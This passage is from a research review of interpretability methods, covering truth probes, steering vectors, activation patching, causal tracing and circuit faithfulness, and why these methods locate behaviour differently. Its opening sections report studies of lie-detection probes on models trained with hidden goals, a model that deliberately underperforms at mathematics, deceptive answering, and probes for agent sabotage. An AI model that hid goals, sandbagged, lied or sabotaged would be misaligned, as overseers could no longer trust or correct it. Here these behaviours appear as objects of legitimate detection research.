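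In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for one broad detector. They trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts from 28 families of falsehoods and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. Their largest probe had a median AUROC of 0.91. The lowest score, 0.63, came from a model trained to do badly at mathematics. That score rose to 0.93 when the transcript included an example of the hidden behavior, so the model may have been unaware of its goal without the example.

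The two papers' numbers are not directly comparable. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor had recognized from the model's written reasoning and honest answers that the monitor had not flagged, which probably made the test easier. They also tried a method without a probe, asking the model whether it was truthful and comparing the probabilities of the two replies, and it had the same median AUROC of 0.91. Varied training data may well have improved the probes, but this comparison can't show by how much.

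Their detector also looks only for statements that the model believes are false, which excludes deception through true but misleading statements. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) include evasion, concealment and partial truths as types of deception, and argue for separate probes. Across ten datasets, a standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.69 and the best single probe reached 0.72. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.80, but they made that choice after seeing the results, which would raise the average even if the probes differed only by chance. Their tests on artificial data suggest that at least some of the gain is real when researchers know the type of deception in advance.

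### How much each choice matters

To measure which choices affect a probe most, Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different training prompts, facts, tokens and layers. Each training prompt was a pair of instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. The choice of pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC, and the choice of layer explained 2.7 percent. In Llama-3.3-70B, the shares were 71.0 and 5.8 percent.

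These shares depend on the range of options compared. In Gemma, the researchers compared dozens of prompt pairs but only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, all between about half and three quarters of the way through the model. The reversals on negated statements happened in roughly the first third. The choice of layer therefore matters little to disagreements between studies that probe the later half of a model, but it can be decisive when a study probes an early layer. Some tasks also need later layers than others. Poulis and colleagues found that probes could recognize correct arithmetic only much deeper in the model than simple facts.

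The prompt can affect how well a probe transfers even when the statements stay the same. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the probe directions learned with the question were almost perpendicular to those learned without it. Probes trained without the question also did much worse at some layers when it was added.

The type of probe has mattered less in the recent studies, with some exceptions. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes for detecting sabotage by AI agents, four types scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other on most of the larger models. On Kimi K3, however, probes that read many tokens and layers reached 0.98, compared with 0.89 for linear probes that read one token. Results kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset. The method mattered more when Bürger and colleagues tested lie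 detection on a small Llama 3 model. Their own method, built around the two truth directions, was right 95 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression and 73 percent for contrast-consistent search.

Probes can disagree because researchers define lying differently. When a model plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat, von Klinski and colleagues call the statement a lie, but a researcher who judges it by the character's beliefs would call it honest. Two probes that each match one of these labels perfectly will give opposite results on every such statement. Better data or a better layer can't resolve this disagreement, because no measurement of the activations can show which label is right.

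## When information can be read from a model but does not drive its behavior

A truth probe can detect false statements even if the model doesn't use that information to choose its answers. Probes and interventions often identify different parts of a network.

Suppose an activation has three entries, and the model answers "yes" whenever the first and third add up to more than zero. On prompts where the right answer is "yes", the activation is (1, 1, 0). On all others, it is (−1, −1, 0).

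| Entry | Probe on this entry | Set it to 0 | Add 2 to it on a "no" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Perfect | Model answers "no" to everything | Answer becomes "yes" |
| Second | Perfect | No change | No change |
| Third | Guesses | No change | Answer becomes "yes" |

On ordinary prompts, only the first entry determines the answer. The second entry is a copy of the first, and nothing later in the model depends on it. The third is always 0 on ordinary prompts, so it carries no information, but changing it still changes the answer. A paper based on probes could locate the behavior in the second entry, while a paper based on steering could locate it in the third.

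### Erasing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of whether BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, uses the information that probes can read from it. They picked properties that probes detect easily, such as part of speech, erased each one from the activations, and measured how well BERT still predicted words.

After one probe's directions are removed, a new probe may find the same property in what remains. The researchers therefore trained a linear probe with weights $W$, applied a projection $P$ chosen so that $WPh = 0$ for every activation $h$, and trained another probe on the result. They repeated this until no probe did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. This can remove hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions, which would damage any model, so they also removed the same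 number of random directions for comparison.

The table shows results for input text that included the words BERT had to predict. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (guessing the most common label) | Word accuracy before | After removing random directions | After erasing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92 (32) | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
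| Named entities | 133 | 94 (86) | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76 (11) | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85 (59) | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

Probes could find the start of a phrase in BERT's representations, but erasing this information did no harm. Erasing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT evidently used that information. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but the evidence is weak because removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

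In one study of BERT, there was practically no correlation between how well a probe detected a property and how much the model relied on it. But the study covered only six properties, so it could have missed even a fairly strong correlation.

Whether a model uses a property also depends on the task. A model can predict a visible word mostly by copying it, and erasing information about where phrases end had no effect on accuracy in that case. When the researchers hid the words, the same erasure had a small effect, lowering accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, compared with 57.3 percent when they erased random directions.

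The two methods also pointed to different layers. Earlier work with probes, on a larger BERT, had placed part of speech in the early layers. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer at a time. When the words were visible, erasing it from layer 11 of 12 did the most damage, although probes could read it in every layer. When the words were hidden, layers 3 and 12 mattered most.

The method may partly explain why late layers seem more important. When the researchers erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers, later layers largely recovered it, and probe accuracy there fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points. After erasure in the second half of the network, it fell by 17 to 46 points. Early erasure is therefore a weaker intervention, so its small effect does not show that early layers are unimportant.

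### The best layer for reading and the best layer for steering

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compares probing and steering in three multimodal models. The best layer for steering was always between 48 and 74 percent of the way through the model, while the best layers for probing were at 29, 81 and 100 percent.

The probe results may be scattered partly because probes reach their maximum score too easily. When all layers score almost the same, which one scores best is a matter of chance. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a probe on the whole activation reached its maximum score at every layer, while the effect of intervening peaked at layer 5.

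A measure without an upper limit can be better for choosing which layer to steer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by d′, which measures how far apart two groups of activations are relative to the spread within each group. Steering at the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 83 percent of the improvement from the best layer. But how well information can be read from a layer does not always predict how well steering works there. In the speech models of *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering there was 0.64 for age in one model and practically zero for gender in another.

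### A truth probe split into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined which parts of a truth probe affect a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" deceptively and used the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues as the probe $w$. A sparse autoencoder split the activation at layer 20 into 16,384 features. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the probe's score is approximately

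$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. The other used the gradient of the logit difference between "True" and "False" with respect to each feature. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common, though chance alone would give less than one.

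The researchers then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features near the top of both rankings changed up to 27 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for features that only the probe ranked highly and 1 percent for random ones. But the 27 percent comes from removing 54 features, and when every set had 16, removing the shared features changed 12 to 13 percent. When the researchers chose features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed further, to 12.2 percent for shared features and 8.5 percent for probe-only ones.

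| Removed at layer 20 | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and strength | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title. Removing the probe's direction changed the answers, so the probe had found a direction that affects behavior. The ranking by alignment failed. It ignores $f_i$, the strength of each feature. Removing a feature subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the activation, so removing an inactive feature has no effect, however well it aligns. Removing features ranked by both alignment and strength had almost the same effect as removing the whole direction, even though this ranking used no information about the model's output. The gradient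 ranking, which was meant to identify what the model uses, did no better by itself than the alignment ranking.

The changes did not make the model honest either. In a test on 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so there were also far more "True" answers to change.

Tiwari and colleagues also trained logistic regression probes with different penalties on large weights. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98 and 100 percent, but the 30 most important features under the strongest penalty had an overlap of only 0.07 with those of the unpenalized probe. Two teams could therefore train similarly accurate probes on the same data and report almost entirely different features.

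### Reading carries over further than steering

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) used the same directions to test reading and steering. The directions stood for categories, such as the country a city belongs to. The researchers tested reading by predicting the country from the city's activation. To test steering, they might subtract the direction for France from the activation for Paris, add the one for Germany, and check whether the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

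For categories of organisms, probing was correct 90 percent of the time in Llama 3.2 3B and 80 percent in Qwen3 14B. Steering succeeded 65 percent of the time in the Llama model but only 12 percent in Qwen. Two teams would therefore disagree about whether the models are similar if one probed them and the other steered them.

The representation also seemed more widely shared across subject areas when tested by reading than by steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers replaced separate mappings for each subject area and level of the hierarchy with a single mapping. Reading accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.66, while steering success fell from 0.56 to 0.36. Directions computed in one subject area often worked for reading in another but rarely for steering. The same could be true of truth directions, since most studies of whether they transfer tested only reading.

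### Steering toward an answer that probes cannot find

In the opposite case, a direction changes the model's behavior, but the result cannot be read from the activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. Each vector was the difference in mean activations between prompts with and without worked examples, and Nadaf added it to the activations on prompts without examples.

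Nadaf read the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to the activations of earlier layers. The lens counted as successful if the right token was among the top ten in more than 10 percent of cases at some layer, and steering counted as successful if it produced the right answer more than 10 percent of the time. Both methods succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models, steering alone in 10, and the lens alone in 3. On the capitals task in Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88 percent, while the lens never exceeded 5.6 percent.

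A small neural network trained as a probe recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases where only steering had worked, so in those 5 the information was present in a form that the lens could not read. A control task with shuffled training labels kept Nadaf from overcounting successes. For the colors of objects, the probe had the right answer among its top ten at least 82 percent of the time, but it did as well or better with shuffled labels, because there are so few color words that listing the common ones is enough to score well.

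Two details of Nadaf's method make the remaining cases less surprising. Nadaf added the same vector for every country, so the vector cannot contain any particular country's capital. At most it can determine which task the model performs, which is also how Nadaf interprets it. Nadaf also ran the main reading tests on unsteered prompts, where the model may not have been about to give the answer.

Steering and reading were also scored differently. A steered reply counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in its first few tokens, whereas the lens test checked for the answer's first token in the next position. At the last layer, the lens shows the model's own prediction. Yet for capitals in Llama, the lens score peaked at 7.8 percent even during steering, when most replies contained the right capital. If that peak includes the last layer, the test must have checked for the wrong token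 in many cases, and some answers that seemed unreadable were about to appear in the reply.

The task and the answer can still be located at different layers. For past tenses in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector worked best at about layer 14, while the answer first became readable with the lens at layer 24. If one paper said the model forms past tenses at layer 14 and another said layer 24, they would seem to disagree, but the first would have located the choice of task and the second the answer.

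### Vectors of equal size

A large enough push in any direction can change an answer, so a successful steering experiment needs a comparison. The usual one is a norm-matched random control, a random vector $r$ scaled to the length of the steering vector $v$:

$$r' = \frac{\|v\|}{\|r\|}\, r$$

Steering vectors often easily outperform random directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues succeeded 56 percent of the time with their own directions and 0.14 percent with random ones. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds two stricter controls, vectors computed from the same examples with shuffled labels and vectors that disrupt unrelated outputs as much as the real vectors do. The average effect was 0.124 for the real vectors and close to zero for random vectors and both stricter controls.

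Passing these tests does not show that a vector is specific to its task. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared function vectors with several alternatives of the same length. They gave the models prompts with scrambled worked examples and measured how far each vector moved the output toward the right answer. A score of 1 means the vector improved the output as much as restoring the last token's activations from an intact prompt in every remaining layer.

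| Vector added | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for this task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector for a different task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Average difference between intact and scrambled prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Random vector | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In Llama, only the vector for the right task helped much, but in Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well. A team that compared Qwen's vector only with a random one would conclude that it represents the past tense, while a team that compared it with the other task's vector would conclude that it doesn't. The researchers tested one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the difference between the models could come from the task or the layer.

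Even a specific vector may not resemble anything the model produces on its own. The function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between an intact and a scrambled prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When shortened to the length of that typical difference, they had almost no effect (0.007 and 0.017). Copying in the intact prompt's activation at the steering layer also had almost no effect.

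Those two tests were likely to fail because of where Shih and colleagues added the vectors. They built them from the outputs of attention heads in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but added them at layers 7 and 8, where a normal run has not yet computed those outputs. The experiment therefore can't show that models lack a natural equivalent of the vector, only that the layer where steering works best may come well before the layer where the model produces the signal.

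Comparing a steering vector with random vectors also does not show what the steering vector represents. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering far outperformed random vectors with the original answer labels, but the advantage disappeared when the labels were reversed. Shih and colleagues reassigned answers to arbitrary labels and found that the effect did not move to the newly correct label. So a vector that seems to represent a concept may partly promote particular output tokens.

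For stronger evidence, Shih and colleagues trained Qwen to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then changed one bit of the state in the activations at a single token, without changing the text. If later layers use that bit, the model should apply the next move to the changed state and write the result. It did so 80 percent of the time under one set of rules and 91 percent under another, compared with about 2 percent for random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, so the edit was not just promoting a fixed answer.

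The two sets of rules used the same kinds of moves, but their effects were in different locations. Blocking a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94 percent of the edit's effect under one set and 24 percent under the other. Under the second set, blocking four connections together removed about 69 percent.

### Necessary, decodable and reversible, yet not transferable

A component can pass several causal tests and still not do what a paper claims. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, put attention heads in three chat models through four tests. For a group of five heads that Qwen needed for adding and subtracting times, the results were:

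| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Ablate the heads | The right answer's log-probability fell by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 on other kinds of problem |
| Decodable | Read the kind of problem from the heads that mattered most | 77 to 91 percent accuracy across Qwen's groups of heads |
| Reversible | Restore the leading head's own activation on the same prompt | Repaired 82 percent of the damage |
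| Transferable | Move its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | No more effect than the control |

The head seems to carry general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add. Moving its activation raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21, but an activation from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised the corresponding score by 1.34. This interpretation is plausible because the head is in the model's first layer, where its input is the individual tokens before any other processing. Quirke details eight other heads or groups of heads. Restoring seven of them also repaired most of the damage, but none transferred an operation cleanly.

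A failed transfer means little unless the method can detect a successful one, so Quirke ran two positive controls. In Qwen, adding a function vector to a prompt that left the task open raised success from 27 to 80 percent, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. The second control used a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, it formed a compact representation of the operation. Steering along that representation raised the rate of switched answers from 4 to 94 percent, compared with 33 percent for the strongest random control.

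These controls show that the method can detect a portable state when the prompt leaves the task open or when a small model keeps the state in one compact place. They do not show that it would detect a state spread over attention heads in a large model whose prompt names another operation, as in the main experiment, so Quirke does not claim that such states are absent. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type.

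### Conflicts between causal studies

Some conflicts disappear once it is clear whether each paper read information from the model or intervened on it. The results on part of speech in BERT and on categories in Qwen3 14B conflict only if we assume that a model uses information wherever it can be read.

Teams can still reach conflicting conclusions when both intervene on the model. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed the language of a model's output, but removing it did not fully erase the original language. One team could conclude that the direction is the model's control for language, while another could conclude that it is one part of a larger representation. Results also depend on how many layers are steered. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at a single layer faded within a few layers and left behavior unchanged, but steering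 over a range of layers changed the output. A team that tried only one layer would have reported that the direction had no causal role.

The wording of the prompt can produce the same kind of disagreement. Function vectors work well in Nadaf's experiments, where no instruction competes with them, but Quirke's vector failed when the prompt contained a competing instruction. Both results are causal, and both could hold for the same vector.

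The difference between reading information from a model and intervening on it best explains disagreements about which layer matters and how widely a representation is shared. It explains little of the dispute over refusal, because nearly all of those papers intervened by adding or removing directions. It explains equally little of the dispute over whether truth has one direction or many, because the main papers on both sides relied on probes.

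## Factual recall: how the patching procedure and the score move the answer

Studies of factual recall show most clearly how the details of an intervention can change where researchers locate a behavior. These details include how researchers alter the input, how many layers they restore at once and how they score the output. When a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", some part of it must link the building to the city, and researchers disagree about which part.

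### Causal tracing on one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find that part. The method runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt, and the researchers save every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, "Space Needle", before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
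3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token position. The rest of the model continues from there.

Repeating the third run for every layer and position produces a map. The score at each point is the indirect effect, the probability that the restoration wins back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

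Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 percentage points at layer 15, almost half of the loss. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

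The researchers also tested the role of the MLPs by freezing them at that token in their corrupted state and restoring the residual stream again. Restoring it in the lowest layers no longer helped, as we would expect if the MLPs above those layers do the recall. Freezing attention had no similar effect.

The map is an average, and some facts don't fit it. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the word "Mitsubishi" determined the answer about the company's headquarters and "Electric" hardly mattered. "Windows" was likewise the decisive word in "Windows Media Player". When the researchers chose the best group of MLP layers separately for each fact, the probability rose to 23.6 percent on average, compared with 15.0 percent at the best fixed location. Picking a maximum always inflates the result somewhat, but the gap also suggests that the best location varies from fact to fact.

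### How later work divided recall between MLPs and attention

The original map had a second site at the last token of the prompt, where restoring attention outputs around layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5 percent, slightly more than restoring MLP outputs at the subject did. Meng and colleagues considered this unsurprising, since the model makes its prediction at that token, and emphasized the subject site, which they had not expected.

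Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information reaches a prompt's last token. In GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, they blocked that token's attention to selected earlier tokens over several consecutive layers. In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent, while blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60 percent, with the largest effect in later layers.

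They also used the logit lens to read the activation at the subject's last token, and checked how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, close to half did. Knocking out parts of the model showed that early MLPs contributed most of this information about the subject. Attention heads in the upper layers then extracted the right attribute in about 70 percent of predictions.

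In both accounts, factual recall depends on MLPs and attention, so they conflict less than a summary such as "facts are in the MLPs" suggests. They differ over what the attention heads do. Meng and colleagues describe heads that copy a finished answer, while Geva and colleagues describe heads that select one attribute from many and often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights.

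They also disagree about whether the important MLPs are in the middle or early layers, and the direction of the intervention could explain part of the disagreement. As in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, restoring activations, as causal tracing does, tends to favor later layers, while knocking components out also reveals the earlier components that the later ones depend on.

The roles of attention and MLPs in factual recall may differ between models. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports that MLPs also extract answers in some multilingual models, and *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention contributes more than MLPs in Qwen-based models.

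### Adding noise or swapping the name

Patching finds only what differs between two runs, so its results depend on how researchers corrupt the input. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but misses those that detect a political leader or make the answer a country.

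Noise removes more information than a swapped name does. When noise replaces "Angela Merkel", the model may no longer represent the subject as a politician, or even as a person. Restoring an activation can then help recover the correct answer by bringing back any of this information, so patching with noise may identify components that patching with a swapped name does not.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with swapped names on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of equal-length factual prompts, such as prompts about two athletes who play different sports. With noise, restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16. With a swapped name, the peak hardly stood out. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored at once.

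They suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact, and found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" task. Normally, the heads that copy the right name give it 58 percent of their attention on average. After a name swap, the heads attend to the new right name in the same way. After noise, they give 26 percent to one name and 21 percent to the other.

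The researchers then restored the heads that steer the copying heads away from one of the names. This recovered all of the logit difference after a name swap but only 49 percent after noise. The heads looked about half as important with noise, probably because the noise had also damaged something that restoring them could not repair.

For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, Zhang and Nanda found that swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than adding noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave almost the same map. Readers therefore can't correct for the corruption method by assuming that noise exaggerates the peaks in a published map.

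The amount of noise matters too. Meng and colleagues used noise three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. With a third of that noise, the model lost so little accuracy that there was hardly anything to restore. They found similar maps when they tried other noise distributions and when they also corrupted the token after the subject. All these variants used noise, so the researchers could not have learned from them that swapping the name instead changes the map.

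*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) includes a check with a similar limit, in a model that sends each token through only a few of its MLPs. The check varies the noise level but keeps the layer and MLP that an earlier search had selected. It can show whether they still matter at other noise levels, but not whether the search would have selected them at those levels.

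Researchers can also replace the subject with a constant vector trained to harm the model's predictions as little as possible. Any remaining harm should then come from the missing information, not from the strangeness of the input. This method is called optimal ablation, and *MIB* (2025) describes the training as starting from the average activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) reports that the method locates factual recall more precisely than noise does. But a more precise result isn't necessarily more accurate, since noise also gave a sharper peak than swapping names did.

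### Choosing which word to change

Some prompts have several words that a researcher could change. In the "John and Mary" task, Zhang and Nanda either replaced the second "John" with "Mary", or replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names. They then restored one attention head at a time and listed the heads with unusually large effects on the logit difference. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

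| Words changed | Heads that favor the right name | Heads that work against it |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

Of the seven heads that favor the right name, only head 9.9 appears in both rows, an overlap of 0.14. Both rows are still correct, because the three heads in the second row copy the name, and most of those in the first help determine which name to copy. All of these heads belong to the circuit that earlier researchers worked out by hand. Two teams that each changed only one part of the prompt, but not the same part, would have published almost entirely different circuits for the same task.

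### The same patches under two scores

Researchers also have to choose a score for the output. Suppose a model can give only two answers, and the logit difference between the right one and the wrong one is $d$. The probability of the right answer is then

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Let $d$ be 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A researcher applies two patches in turn, and each adds 1.5 to $d$.

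| State of the model | Logit difference | Probability | Share of the logit gap recovered by this patch | Share of the probability gap recovered by this patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | −3 | 0.047 | | |
| After the first patch | −1.5 | 0.182 | 25% | 15% |
| After the second patch | 0 | 0.500 | 25% | 35% |
| Clean run | 3 | 0.953 | | |

The two patches are equally important when measured by logit difference, but the second is more than twice as important as the first when measured by probability. Applying them in the opposite order would reverse the probability ranking.

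Measuring by probability also gives more weight to a few large effects than to many small ones. Suppose that restoring one layer at the last subject token adds 3 to $d$, and restoring any one of three layers at a middle token of the name adds 1.2. If we test each restoration separately and add the results, the last token totals 3 and the middle token 3.6, so the middle token matters more. Measured by probability, the restoration at the last token recovers 50 percent of the gap and each one at the middle token about 10 percent, so the last token matters 1.6 times as much as the middle one.

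Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLPs at the last subject token over all layers and divided them by the corresponding total for the middle tokens of the subject:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A team would report that the last subject token matters most if it swapped names and scored by probability, but that the middle tokens matter more if it used noise and scored by logit difference.

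Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. After Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, which fell short of their −0.027 cutoff for detecting a negative effect, although the logit difference identified it. When they used noise instead, the answer kept a probability of 0.13, so patching could lower it enough to detect the head.

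Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can rise when a patch merely damages the model, because the corrupted run favors the wrong answer. In the example above, a patch that left the model with no preference would move $d$ from −3 to 0 and seem to recover half the gap without supplying any information about the right answer. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this.

Papers still use both scores. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) follows Zhang and Nanda's advice and uses the logit difference to locate attention heads in models that process images and text. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, score factual recall by the share of the probability gap that a patch recovers.

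### One layer or ten

The MLP peak also depends on restoring several layers together. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP output usually had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at once and plotted the result at a layer near the middle of the group. A peak at layer 17 therefore reflects the combined effect of restoring layers 13 to 22.

Zhang and Nanda compared restoring neighboring layers together with restoring one layer at a time and adding up the effects. Using noise to corrupt the input and probability as the score, as in the original study, they found that joint restoration gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects for groups of three, five and ten layers. Single layers showed at most a weak peak. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring neighboring layers together keeps corrupted information from entering between them,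 or that the layers carry out a step that none could complete alone.

The score could produce the same pattern even if the layers don't work together. In the two-answer example, each patch alone recovers 15 percent of the probability gap, but both together recover 50 percent, 1.67 times the sum. The score can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20 percent whichever score they used.

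Park and Jo repeated causal tracing on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, they found an MLP site in the early to middle layers at the last subject token. But they added noise of three standard deviations, patched groups of layers and measured the effect in probability, the same choices that had sharpened the peak in GPT-2 XL. Their tracing results therefore extend the original finding to new models but don't test how much it depends on the procedure.

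Two of their other checks give more evidence on this. A gradient-based method pointed to the same token and layers, and knocking out MLPs at the last subject token did the most harm in the early to middle layers. Geva and colleagues had also knocked out MLPs and found that the early ones matter at this token. There is good evidence, then, that MLPs process the subject in roughly the first half of these models. The evidence is weaker that their effect peaks sharply in the middle layers, or that the last subject token matters more than the rest of the name.

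### How the ablation defines the task

Researchers who ablate components face a similar choice of replacement value. Zero ablation erases everything a component contributes, while mean ablation, which substitutes an average, and resample ablation, which substitutes a value from another prompt, erase only what varies between prompts.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how such choices affect faithfulness, meaning how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior when researchers ablate everything else. They compared seven earlier studies of circuits and similar structures, and no two used the same procedure.

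For the "John and Mary" circuit in GPT-2 small, faithfulness is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. The researchers who found the circuit had replaced the outputs of all other components with averages and obtained 87 percent. Miller and colleagues changed one part of this test at a time:

- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of the components, raised the score substantially. The median was well over 100 percent, which means that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.
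- Values from other prompts gave lower scores than averages.
- Ignoring the token positions in the circuit's definition, and ablating other components at every position, also lowered the score.
- Averaging over more prompts to compute the replacement values raised it.

The original researchers defined their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions. The test that best fits this definition gives a score above 100 percent, which suggests that the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer.

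The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. If the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85 percent. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75 and 500, gives 288 percent. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit. That circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

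They also tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8b for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced the activations outside the circuit with values from a prompt about a player of another sport, the circuit was never right. It did far better when they used averages over all three sports. The prompts about other players supplied evidence for a wrong answer, which the averages do not. Replacing the whole model's activations gave an accuracy of about 33 percent with averages, the same as guessing, and 0 with values from the other player. The circuit's low score does not refute the original claim, because those researchers wanted to find where recall happens, not a circuit that could answer alone.

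Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps define the task, and they demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. At each position in a string, the program computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every string. Replacing its value with one from another string changes nothing, so resample ablation leaves the connection out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so under that method the connection has to be in the circuit.

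Earlier researchers counted this connection as part of the correct circuit but searched with resample ablation, so their algorithms seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues used resample ablation to define the correct circuit as well, and had all three algorithms test connections. Each algorithm then recovered the circuit perfectly.

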